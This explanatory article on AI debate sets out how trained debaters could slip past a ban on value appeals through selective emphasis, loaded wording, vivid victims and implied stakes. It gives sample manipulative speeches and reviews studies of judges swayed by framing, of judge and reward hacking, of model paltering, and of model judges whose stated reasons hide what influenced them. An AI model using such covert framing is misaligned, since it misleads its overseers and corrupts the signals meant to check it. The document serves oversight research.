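# Covert value appeals in AI debate: how framing gets around bans on moral and consequence arguments

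## AI debate, the ban on value appeals, and four ways around it

AI debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems, called debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or another AI model. The judge decides which answer is correct, and the training process turns that verdict into a reward. Debate is one method of scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

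A debater rewarded according to the judge's verdicts will tend to learn whatever persuades the judge. Evidence does, but so can a value appeal, in which the debater asks the judge to favour an answer because of what is good, fair or decent rather than because of evidence that it is true. In one kind of value appeal, the consequence appeal, the debater points to what will happen if the judge decides one way or the other. The designer of a debate could forbid all value appeals, including consequence appeals, but debaters might then learn to get the same effect from a covert appeal, in which they convey a value judgement through their selection and wording of facts without stating it.

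### The game and its central claim

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the simplest version of the game. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A judge reads the exchange and names a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

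The running example is a choice of holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The first debater then says the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step a debater brings up the fact that hurts the other side most, so the judge weighs considerations they would not have thought of alone.

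The debate method depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, they hope training will settle at a point where both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, because any lie would let the opponent win.

They support the hope with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem takes. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one adviser can give H a piece of evidence x, the answer is yes when H(q, x) accepts for some x, and this covers the class NP. Debate adds an opponent who picks the most damaging reply y, so the first debater needs an x for which H(q, x, y) accepts for every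 y. When the number of alternating turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

The theorem lets the designer choose H to suit the problem, and H then makes its final check without error, so loaded wording cannot sway it. There is no similar guarantee for a human judge, and Irving and colleagues say that whether the central claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

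Their own small experiment is relevant to covert appeals because the dishonest player could mislead only through selective emphasis, that is, by giving prominence to true facts that favour one side and leaving out or burying the others. They trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels and made it the judge. Two players saw the whole image, committed to different digits, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels. Neither could lie about a pixel. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time; given six pixels from the debate, it sided with the honest player 88.9 per cent of the time. The dishonest player, which could choose any of the nine false digits, still won on about one image in nine.

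Since then, experiments with language models have produced mixed results for debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports tests on code and logic problems with checkable answers, in which a proposer offered an answer and a critic attacked it. The tests compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. Debate helped the judge significantly more in three of five model pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's speeches as claims to verify. In the other two, debate made no difference, and the judge's verification rate fell by tens of percentage points once a critic had spoken. A judge that summarises speeches without checking them seems more likely to be swayed by how they present the facts, though the experiment did not test that.

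### The pull towards the judge's values

In the original game, neither debater has to defend a falsehood, because both may pick the same answer. Irving and colleagues hoped that convincing the judge would then mean "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship". They suggested telling judges to punish misleading moves that the opponent exposes.

Irving and colleagues also saw that this hope could fail because of belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by their prior beliefs rather than its logic. They thought it likely that optimal debaters would use strategies to influence that bias, for better or worse. In their example, a debater makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. The opponent shows that the weaker point is misleading, which should decide the debate, but the judge may be tempted to keep believing the emotional one.

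Training encourages value appeals when they help a debater win. Suppose that a sentence about injured children raises a debater's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, and that a sentence of sound evidence raises it by the same amount. Because the reward depends only on the verdict, training strengthens both habits equally. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes debate as an amplifier for largely this reason. Debate may remove biases if the judge is strong, but it may make them worse if the judge has an ethical bias and likes to hear it confirmed. The article also mentions that an AI system could learn to make policy arguments in coded racial language because they sound more convincing. Such language is a covert appeal because no sentence states the prejudice openly, which leaves nothing specific to strike out.

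Some of this pull is present before any debate training. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked four language models (GPT-o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to take positions on 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. They asked each question five times, took the most common answer as the model's prior belief, and dropped every question on which a model changed its answer when the question was paraphrased, which left 145. They then told a model that it would argue before a judge who was likely to hold the opposite view, and asked it to choose a side to defend. In one case, the model had ranked doing one's duty above retribution, and the judge was described as a vindictive person who favored vigilante justice.

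When the judge's persona was described, the models frequently abandoned their prior belief for the side that suited the judge, but they rarely did so without a description. The difference was significant in debate and in consultancy (p < 0.0001 on McNemar's test, which compares paired yes-or-no outcomes). The GPT models switched more often when they expected an opponent, while Claude and Gemini switched more often when they expected none.

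This is good evidence that a model told to persuade will take account of the judge's values, but weaker evidence on nearly every other question here. The prompt stated that the goal was to convince the judge, so switching sides was a sensible reading of the task. Carro and colleagues measured which side the models chose, but not whether they also chose facts or words to please the judge. The experiment also can't show that switching sides makes a debater more persuasive, because the model that actually judged the debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had no persona and was told to stay objective. All four models were more persuasive to that judge when they defended their initial beliefs, though Carro and colleagues call their way of measuring belief relatively weak. They take the result as support for the central claim that lying is the harder side of the game. It may also mean that pandering makes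 debaters less persuasive when they have misjudged their audience.

### What a ban could say, and who would enforce it

The case for banning value appeals is that training treats the judge's verdict as evidence of which answer is true. Once a value appeal has swayed the judge, the verdict reflects which answer the judge would like to be true, or would feel better about announcing, and the debaters learn from that. Most talk of consequences in training is also fictional, because no one changes a real policy, such as a speed limit, based on a practice round.

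A narrow ban would cover only explicit sentences that tell the judge what a decent person would decide or describe what the verdict will bring about. A wider ban could extend to evaluative vocabulary, or to every statement that does not bear on whether the answer is true. A designer could instead prescribe a style. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* raises the possibility that people judge calm, factual statements better than speeches that trigger strong emotions, in which case one might restrict debaters to the calm style. It adds that the opposite could be true. Irving and colleagues cite some evidence for this, a 2011 result by Goel and Vartanian in which strong negative emotions went with less belief bias.

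The simplest way to enforce a ban is to instruct debaters to follow it, but current experiments mostly instruct them to do the opposite. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) asks its debaters for "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric" and tells them that winning is the primary objective. Carro and colleagues used the same wording. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) comes closer to a ban, with a prompt telling debaters that the judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric and presentation. However, the same prompt asks them to show "practical consequences", which suits a debate over a motion but would conflict with a rule against consequence appeals. In any case, debaters can break an instruction without penalty unless the judge or someone else marks them down for it.

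The closest thing to an enforced rule in debate training is the word limit that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini model to play both proposer and critic on mathematics problems before a weaker Gemini judge. The judge voted eight times on each problem; the proposer's reward was its share r of the votes, and the critic's was 1 − r. A critic that exceeded its limit of 50, 100 or 150 words lost reward in proportion to the excess. They also told the judge to ignore persuasive language, and in some runs told the critic to act as an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. Kenton and colleagues think that, without measures to restrict the players, debate training will probably end in judge hacking, where a player wins by exploiting the judge's errors and biases without having the better case.

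A penalty on value appeals could take the same form. If v is a classifier's score for how much value appeal a speech contains and λ is the penalty per unit, the debater's reward becomes r − λv. Unlike a word count, which a program can compute exactly, v is an estimate, and the classifier may be open to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Kenton and colleagues report that even the word limit kept the critic from explaining its objections with enough nuance and clarity. A ban that restricted vocabulary or context could do that too, and it would hinder honest debaters along with the others.

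The remaining option is a referee, which can be a person, model or classifier, that checks speeches for forbidden moves but does not decide the question. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes training debaters not to make certain types of argument, or having a mediator screen out those arguments before the judge sees them. Removing a forbidden sentence stops it from influencing the judge, whereas a debater may decide that a penalized sentence is worth the penalty because the judge still reads it. But removing a passage by mistake deprives the judge of evidence, which a mistaken penalty does not do.

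### Consequences that are evidence

Any of these enforcers would need to know which mentions of consequences to allow. The post on evidence law quotes a usable test from the United States Federal Rules of Evidence. Evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. In terms of probability, a statement s is relevant to an answer A when P(A | s) differs from P(A).

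In a debate about whether a new drug lowers blood pressure, one debater might tell the judge, "If you say no, patients will lose hope." That would be a consequence of the verdict and doesn't change the probability that the drug works, so a ban should prohibit the argument. The other debater might say, "If the drug worked, the patients who took it would have needed fewer other prescriptions, and they did not." This argument is also about consequences, but they would result from the drug working rather than from the verdict. Whether they occurred is evidence, so a referee who removed the argument would leave the judge less informed.

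A judge can't answer some questions, such as "Should the hospital adopt the drug?", without considering consequences. Irving and colleagues use "Should we interview Eve?" as a sample question, and they rely on debaters to point out harm. If one debater gives a long answer that would have bad consequences if someone acted on it, the other should be able to warn the judge while most of the answer stays hidden. A filter that removed every mention of consequences would block that warning. The ban therefore has to depend on the question. It can rarely apply to practical or moral questions, and it makes most sense for factual questions whose answers don't depend on the values of the people involved.

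### Four speeches about a speed limit

In a fictional example with made-up figures, a town lowers the speed limit on one road. The road had 40 serious injuries in the year before the change and 34 in the year after. Over the same period, serious injuries on comparable roads, where the limit stayed the same, fell from 100 to 92. The debate question is whether the lower limit cut serious injuries by at least 10 per cent relative to comparable roads.

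Injuries fell from 40 to 34 on the changed road, a ratio of 0.85, and from 100 to 92 on the comparable roads, a ratio of 0.92. The relative fall is 1 − 0.85/0.92, about 7.6 per cent, so the answer is no. The question is about recorded counts, and the example ignores chance variation. One fewer injury on the changed road would have made the relative fall 10.3 per cent and the answer yes.

The debaters' file contains three more facts. One of the 40 people injured in the first year was an eight-year-old girl on her way to school. About 300 children walk to school along the road. Councillors will read the verdict before they vote next month on whether to keep the lower limit.

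A debater who has to argue for "yes" could make an openly moral speech:

> "Six fewer people suffered serious injuries on this road last year. If you answer no, the council will bring the old speeds back and children will be hurt. No decent person would put a percentage point above a child's safety. Answer yes."

Any referee would stop this speech, because its second sentence appeals to consequences and its third to decency. Without them, only a raw count is left. In the next four speeches, the debater makes only true statements and never tells the judge what to value. The debater also never says outright that the answer is yes, because that would be false, but the judge knows from the format which side the debater is on.

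Selective emphasis needs two sentences:

> "Serious injuries on this road fell by 15 per cent, from 40 to 34, after the limit changed. The question is about a fall of 10 per cent."

The debater has left out the comparable roads, and with them the correction that lowers 15 per cent to 7.6. With an indifferent judge, this would be only bad statistics. It becomes a covert value appeal when the debater selects facts that a judge who cares about road deaths and injuries will gladly accept without looking further.

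Human debaters have found this route with little help. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes trials at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 in which people argued for right and wrong answers to tricky physics problems. The dishonest side often broke the problem down in the wrong way, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer within that framing. It also often took control of the debate and steered it away from its own weak points. In response, Barnes and colleagues changed the rules so that both sides had to present their own argument at the same time and later rounds narrowed to a single disputed claim. The trials show how far true statements can mislead, but because physics problems carry little moral charge, they don't show what appeals to values would add.

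Language models can drift the same way when they are rewarded for pleasing people. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues studied paltering, the use of literally true statements to mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns while omitting its high risks. In a simulated shop, paltering rose by 57.8 per cent after the shopping assistant was trained on human ratings of its replies. Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each misleading habit harmed the shopper's purchase. After the training, paltering's effect went from −0.49 to −0.89 on their scale of benefit to the user, making it more damaging than any other habit they measured, including making claims without evidence. The study is related but doesn't test a ban, because the assistant had no opponent to supply what it left out and nobody had forbidden it anything.

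With loaded terms, words that describe and evaluate at once, the debater can afford to give every figure:

> "In the year before the council tamed this road, it claimed 40 victims. In the first year of protection it claimed 34. The roads that went without protection claimed 100 victims, then 92."

A judge who does the division will still get 7.6 per cent. But the debater calls the lower limit "protection", which assumes that the limit protects. A referee could test the wording by replacing "protection" with "the lower limit" and "claimed 40 victims" with "had 40 serious injuries", then checking whether any factual content is lost. In this case, none is. The test is harder to apply where no neutral word exists, or where the two sides disagree about which word is neutral.

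A vivid example also leaves the arithmetic intact:

> "Serious injuries fell from 40 to 34 here, and from 100 to 92 on comparable roads. One of the 40 was an eight-year-old girl on her way to school."

The girl is already in the count, so mentioning her adds nothing to the estimate. The persuasion comes from the choice of case. The hundred people injured on the comparable roads in the same year appear in the speech only as a number, though each of them had a story too. Forbidding such examples would be awkward, because giving one case is an ordinary and often helpful way to explain a number.

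Implied stakes, finally, are a mention of who is affected, or of what depends on the verdict, that leaves the judge to draw the consequence appeal:

> "Serious injuries fell from 40 to 34 here, and from 100 to 92 on comparable roads. About 300 children walk to school along this road. The council will have your verdict when it votes on the limit next month."

This is the openly moral speech without its conclusion. The relevance test excludes the last sentence, because the date of a council vote cannot change how far injuries fell in the past. The sentence about the children is harder to classify. If few children walk along the roads used for comparison, the figure of 300 may be evidence that those roads are not comparable. A referee reading the sentence alone cannot tell whether the debater intends it as evidence or as a moral appeal, and the judge may take it as both.

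The same file would help a debater arguing for "no" before a judge who resents speed limits. The debater would call the limit a clampdown and use the vivid example of a nurse whom it makes late for work. That debater would win with the correct answer, but the reward would still be a poor one because it would partly reinforce knowing what this judge likes to hear. Most questions that people want to settle by debate also won't have a formula like 1 − 0.85/0.92 that the judge can use. When the judge has to weigh evidence by impression, wording and emphasis have more influence on the verdict.

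No published experiment appears to train debaters under an explicit ban on moral or consequence appeals, so there is only indirect evidence on whether training would lead them to speeches like these four and how far judges would be swayed. Four kinds of cases each test part of the question: people and automated judges who see the same facts presented differently, training runs that reward persuasion, a corpus of moral appeals that annotators have tried to label, and courts, which have long restricted what advocates may say to a jury.

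## Human judges: the same facts presented differently

A covert appeal works on a human judge only if the choice and wording of facts can change the verdict. The most direct test of this is *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues at Brown University. They took AI debates about detective stories, rewrote one side's speeches to exploit known weaknesses in human judgement, and asked people to judge the debates.

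### Four mysteries with one side rewritten

The stories were short puzzles with known solutions: a missing quarterback, a stolen necklace, a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. One debater accused the true culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect who had done worst in readers' votes on the original puzzle. Both had to keep to the facts but could interpret them as they liked. In the necklace debate, one side could point to a guest whose heels would have marked the bedroom carpet, and the other to a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets. Each debate had six speeches, in which both sides retold the case, then made their accusations, then replied. The judges read the debate without seeing the original story.

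Liu and colleagues first generated a plain debate for each of four stories. They then regenerated one side's accusation and reply in one of four styles and left the other side's speeches unchanged. For each style, they made two versions with the true side restyled and two with the false side restyled, for a total of 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates.

| Style | What changed in the speeches | Shift towards the manipulated side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
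|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The debater kept returning to one fact from the opening as the standard for weighing the rest | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacies | The debater used a faulty form of argument, such as a straw man or a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | The debater described ordinary facts in legal or forensic language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Verbosity | The debater added a second supporting reason, with its own facts | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

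Four hundred people recruited online each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the side that accused the real culprit. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of them, nearly all for reading implausibly fast, which left 369.

With the four styles pooled, verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). This is half the difference between how often judges chose the first speaker when that speaker's speeches were manipulated (66.9 per cent) and when the second speaker's were (49.7 per cent). None of the four styles had a significant effect alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each, and a test detected no differences between the styles. The study is therefore decent evidence that presentation moved verdicts, though it provides little evidence about any particular style.

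Verbosity added evidence as well as changing the presentation, and a judge who prefers a side with two reasons to a side with one may be judging well. The other three styles used the planned facts of the plain debate, and their estimates are only a little lower, so the extra evidence probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The published counts give a rough idea of how much such a shift would matter in training. In the 297 debates with a manipulation, the manipulated side won about 59 per cent of the time, and the side accusing the true culprit won about 52 per cent. A reward based on these verdicts would have favoured the manipulation over being right. But this comparison depends on the judges having been close to chance. When the evidence is clearer, verdicts should depend more on the truth and less on presentation.

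In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8 per cent of the time, slightly more often than when the first speaker was manipulating. On the raw figures, manipulation did not help the first speaker, and the whole shift in judges' choices came from debates in which the second speaker used it. The plain group had only 72 judges, so the 70.8 per cent could easily be ten points off in either direction. But manipulation may mainly help a side that would otherwise be behind, whereas the statistical model assumes that it helps both sides equally.

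Speaking order appeared to matter more than any of the styles. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates the difference was wider, at 75 against 32 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe the order as balanced because the true side opened in two of the four stories. However, no story ran in both orders, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and some of the difference may come from the stories themselves. There is some reason to think the stories don't explain all of it, since six language models judging the four plain debates picked the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts. One would expect a higher number if the first speaker simply had the stronger case.

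### Judges who noticed

After the verdict, Liu and colleagues asked the judges whether they had noticed biased argument and which side had used more of it. Of the 297 who had read a manipulated debate, 88 (30 per cent) correctly identified the side that had. Those 88 had voted for that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for everyone else (p = 0.014).

These results don't establish that noticing a manipulation protects against it, because judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, and those who had rejected a side had a reason to call it biased. Judges were also poor at detecting manipulation. Biased argument was reported by 55.2 per cent of those who read a manipulated debate and by 48.6 per cent of those who read a plain one, where none had been added. Only 11 per cent of those who read a manipulated debate could identify the style used. Prior familiarity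 with the bias made no difference to how often judges sided with the manipulator, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

Judges who named the manipulated side were also no better at finding the culprit (52 per cent against 51). Half of the manipulations favoured the true side, so a judge who marks down manipulation will reject right answers about as often as wrong ones. Such a judge would still be useful in training, because debaters would gain less from manipulating.

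Attention to hard evidence didn't help much either. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdicts were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest steering judges towards such evidence, perhaps with checklists. But much of the difference in accuracy comes from the necklace story, where the heel marks were the decisive clue. And in the manipulated debates, judges who relied on physical evidence sided with the manipulator 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the other judges. Judges can apparently attend to the facts and still accept a debater's framing of them.

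### How close this comes to a covert appeal

None of the four styles was designed to appeal to the judge's values, but two of the seven fallacies that Liu and colleagues used come close. In their instructions, begging the question can mean building the conclusion into a loaded description, as the debater in the speed-limit example did by calling the lower limit "protection". Moral equivalence means giving a minor wrong the label of a grave one. Their example is the claim that filing evidence late is no different from destroying it, since both keep the truth from the jury. A debater can do this without telling the judge what to value. The results combine all seven fallacies into one estimate, so they don't show whether these two had a larger effect than the others.

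The stories also contained little that was likely to engage judges' values. Liu and colleagues left out serious crimes to spare their participants discomfort. Of the 242 judges whose written explanations they analysed, only 11 relied mainly on motive, character or sympathy. A debate about injured children might produce larger shifts, or it might make judges more wary.

Every debate also involved selective emphasis. Liu and colleagues told each debater to open with the facts that incriminated the suspect it accused and the facts that cleared the other one, without drawing conclusions. These openings are almost a pure case of selective emphasis, but they were identical in every version of a story, so their effect on the verdict can't be isolated. Measuring it would require more debates in which one side opened with a balanced account.

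Two features of the design probably made the shift larger. First, Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away from it; otherwise they generated a new one. Unscreened jargon would presumably have less effect. Second, the opponent had no chance to expose misleading moves, which Irving and colleagues counted on opponents to do. It replied to the argument's planned content rather than its wording, so no one told the judge that the forensic vocabulary was empty or pointed out the straw man.

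A debater in training would have far more opportunity to find what works. The screening by model judges was a crude version of the same process, with a few attempts per debate and models in place of people, and it still produced speeches that swayed people. Liu and colleagues did not train any debaters, and they note that their results don't show whether debaters would develop these strategies unprompted.

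### Wording and emphasis

Psychologists have tested the wording of morally charged facts much more often, though outside debates. In the best-known experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman, participants read that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and 72 per cent favoured it over a gamble. The other group read that 400 people would die under the same programme, and 22 per cent favoured it. Both versions describe the same outcome accurately, so fact-checking would not rule out either one.

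That experiment found a larger effect than is usual. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants in which researchers described the same options in positive or negative terms. In experiments that showed each group only one version, the groups' judgements differed by an average of half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). Correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results, reduced this to d = 0.22, which McDonald and colleagues call small but significant. As a rough guide, if a yes-or-no question would otherwise split people evenly, an effect of 0.50 means that 60 per cent answer yes under one wording and 40 per cent under the other, while an effect of 0.22 means 54 and 46 per cent.

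Politicians more often frame an issue by choosing what to emphasise, such as whether a controversial march is a matter of free speech or of public safety. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on different types of political framing. They found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects in the more realistic experiments where frames compete. A judge's verdict is probably closer to an attitude than to behaviour such as voting, since the judge loses nothing by giving it. But frames compete in a debate, so the small effects are more relevant.

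The closest evidence on loaded terms concerns swaps of a single word or phrase. In *Controlling the narrative*, Walker, Turpin and colleagues (2021) had 1,906 US residents evaluate actions described in agreeable or disagreeable terms, such as "enhanced interrogation" or "torture". The agreeable terms made evaluations more favourable. A more detailed description of the action reduced this effect but did not remove it, which is mildly encouraging for debate because the opponent can supply detail. But participants regarded both kinds of description as largely truthful, so a judge watching for lies may let a loaded term pass.

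*Euphemism as a Powerful Framing Device That Influences Moral Judgments* reports a similar pattern for bribery and fraud. Across experiments with 3,081 participants, softer labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe and weakened people's wish to see it punished.

All of this research measures how people evaluate an action or a policy, but a debate judge has to answer a factual question. A covert appeal succeeds there only if the wording changes how the judge feels about the matter and that feeling then changes what the judge believes. The research on wording supports the first step. Belief bias, which Irving and colleagues worried about, is one way the second could happen. Liu and colleagues did measure factual verdicts, but their manipulations mostly worked by other means, such as making an argument sound expert. An experiment that tested both steps would vary only how morally loaded the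 wording of a speech is and ask judges a question with a known answer.

### One victim among many

The speech that singled out the eight-year-old girl relies on the identifiable victim effect, people's tendency to give more help to a specific person than to anonymous or statistical victims. The evidence for this effect is weaker than its reputation, though it is familiar in fundraising and may look like the most powerful way around a ban.

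Across 41 tests, the average correlation between identifying a victim and the help people offered was r = 0.05, a very small effect equivalent to d = 0.10, or a split of about 52 to 48 on the scale used above. The effect was most reliable in a narrow set of circumstances, typically when a request for money came with a photograph of one poor child who was not to blame for the need. A later reanalysis of the same experiments corrected for publication bias and put the average at r = 0.002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that the statistical method behind that kind of figure pulls estimates towards zero, and that a result near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. Even if that objection is right, the uncorrected average was small.

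Direct attempts to reproduce the effect have also had poor results. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of a 2007 donation experiment by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic. That replication, by Maier and colleagues in 2024, found an effect of zero to three decimal places. *The elusive power of the individual victim* reports that charitable appeals about one victim and appeals about many produced no difference in donations, volunteering or support for a policy.

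But *Helping one or helping many*, which pooled 95 samples with 13,259 people, concluded that people help less as the number of victims grows, a pattern called compassion fade. Both findings can be true, because the number of victims is separate from the amount of identifying detail. Compassion fade would give a debater a reason to mention one injured girl rather than forty injured people, whether or not the judge learns her age.

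*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* suggests a reason for the gap between reputation and results. In its experiments, a picture or personal story about one child reliably affected people's emotions but mostly left their willingness to donate unchanged. In one case, a letter from the parents of a child with cancer stirred more emotion than a description of a hospital's work, but people were willing to give less. If verdicts behave like donations, a debater could stir strong emotion in the judge and gain little. But a judge gives up less by deciding that a road-safety measure worked than a donor does by giving away money, so emotion may influence verdicts more easily.

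Vivid detail can also turn people against the victim. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* pooled 55 results from fifty years of research on victim derogation, in which people rate innocent victims less favourably because undeserved suffering threatens their belief that the world is just. The overall effect was small, but it was larger in studies with more emotionally powerful material. Those studies also tended to be older, so the effect of vividness is hard to separate from how old the study is. A debater trained on verdicts would presumably learn to use vivid examples only with the judges and topics where they help it win, so the average over many experiments may underestimate what it could achieve with them. Most evidence on how vivid material affects verdicts comes from mock trials in which researchers showed jurors graphic exhibits.

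On these figures, loaded wording seems more useful to a debater than a named victim. It has a small but fairly consistent effect on moral evaluations, and people tend not to regard it as dishonest. Selective emphasis may be stronger than either when the opponent fails to supply the missing facts, but its effect depends on what the judge would have made of those facts, and no average effect size captures that. None of these experiments directly tests implied stakes, because none asked people a factual question while hinting at whom the answer would affect. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the judges had 50 cents at stake and the suspects were fictional.

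## Automated judges that respond to stakes, viewpoint and emotion

Most debate training uses a language model as the judge, because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. Such training rewards an appeal only if it sways the model, whether or not it would also sway people. Liu and colleagues used model judges mainly to screen the speeches they showed to people. Most other evidence on model judges comes from outside debate, in studies where researchers asked models to grade answers or settle moral disputes and varied one feature of what the models read.

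### Stakes in the judge's instructions

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a judge the consequences of its verdicts changes those verdicts. They assembled 1,520 answers to requests for harmful material from two standard test sets, HarmBench and WildGuard, and to ordinary questions from a third, MT-Bench. The answers were split equally into sound, subtly harmful or misleading, openly harmful, and refusals. For a question about household chemicals, the sound answer warned that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas, while the subtly harmful one described the same reaction as general knowledge and left out the safety advice.

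Each judge labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. The neutral set was only "You are a helpful AI assistant." Each of the other three added a different consequence for the models under evaluation: low scores would lead to retraining, low scores would lead to permanent removal from use, or high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users. The outcome measure was the verdict shift, the change in the percentage of answers the judge called unsafe compared with the neutral instructions, so a negative shift means the judge was more lenient.

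Three judges, four sets of instructions and 1,520 answers make 18,240 verdicts. The subtly harmful answers moved most. For those in HarmBench, the judges gave the following percentages of unsafe verdicts:

| Judge | Neutral | Retraining | Removal | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 34.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 33.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.7 | 32.7 | 33.3 | 31.3 |

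The largest fall, from 33.1 to 23.3 per cent, came when DeepSeek-R1-32B was given a note that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected this note to make judges stricter, because it attached a reward to high scores instead of a penalty to low ones. They speculate that training on human preferences has left models inclined to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. But the neutral instructions contained no note, so some of the shift may come from adding any "important context" at all. An irrelevant note of the same length would have separated the two explanations.

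Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency, depending on the judge and the note. The nine averages in their detailed results for HarmBench and WildGuard are smaller, from 0.3 to 2.6 points, but all are towards leniency. Most of the effect comes from HarmBench, where 30 of 36 comparisons moved towards leniency. On WildGuard, 16 moved towards leniency and 13 towards harshness. On MT-Bench, DeepSeek-V3 became more lenient towards flawed answers but harsher towards refusals. This is reasonable evidence that a sentence about stakes can change borderline verdicts, but the size and even the direction of the effect seem to depend on the material.

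The result also doesn't translate directly into debate, because a debate judge has to pick a side and can't be lenient to everyone as a grader can. The equivalent would be a judge that favours the side whose defeat would do more harm, which the experiment did not test. The shift also made Qwen2.5-72B more accurate on the sound HarmBench answers, of which it called 10 per cent unsafe under neutral instructions and 7.3 per cent under each of the notes.

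### Reasons that leave out the cue

DeepSeek-R1-32B writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched its reasoning under the three notes, which they count as 4,560 judgments, for words about retraining, removal, deployment or stakes, and found none. A referee who checked this reasoning for signs of a consequence appeal would therefore have cleared every verdict, including those the note had changed. To catch the effect, the referee would have to compare the judge's verdicts with and without the suspect sentence. The comparison would need many cases, because this judge's output varies somewhat from run to run and any single reversal could be chance.

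The search covered one judge and a fixed list of words, so it could have missed a paraphrase. A count of exactly zero is also a little surprising, because the list included "consequence" and "production", which are likely to appear by chance when a model reasons about dangerous chemicals. It would be worth reading a sample of the reasoning before relying on the figure.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) reports similar evidence from two other judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. Each model had to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. The texts were 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, with invented labels saying who had written each text or when. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 per cent of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other was labelled 1950, but 42 per cent of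 the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini the figures were 58 and 42 per cent.

On the same questions, labels about the author had smaller effects. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62 per cent of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44 per cent of the time when the labels were swapped. On the stories, swapping the labels "human" and "language model" moved Gemini's choices by 22 points, while swapping the dates moved them by only 4. Some of the other differences were only 3 to 7 points, which is weak evidence with 100 pairs. The models never mentioned a label when giving their reasons, and instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

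Some use of these labels is defensible, since an expert's explanation is probably better on average and one from 1950 may be out of date. A judge that relied on them openly would be less of a problem for a referee. Marioriyad and colleagues asked the model for its choice first and its reason second, so the reason justified a verdict it had already given. Their result shows that such justifications are a poor guide to what influenced the judge, but it has less bearing on reasoning that comes before the verdict.

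In other experiments, the influence is visible in the judge's text. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave judges the record of an AI agent's work, along with tools to check the result. They then added a false note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's original one. Depending on the judge and the task, the note overturned up to 40 per cent of correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied, as the task required, but still failed the agent.

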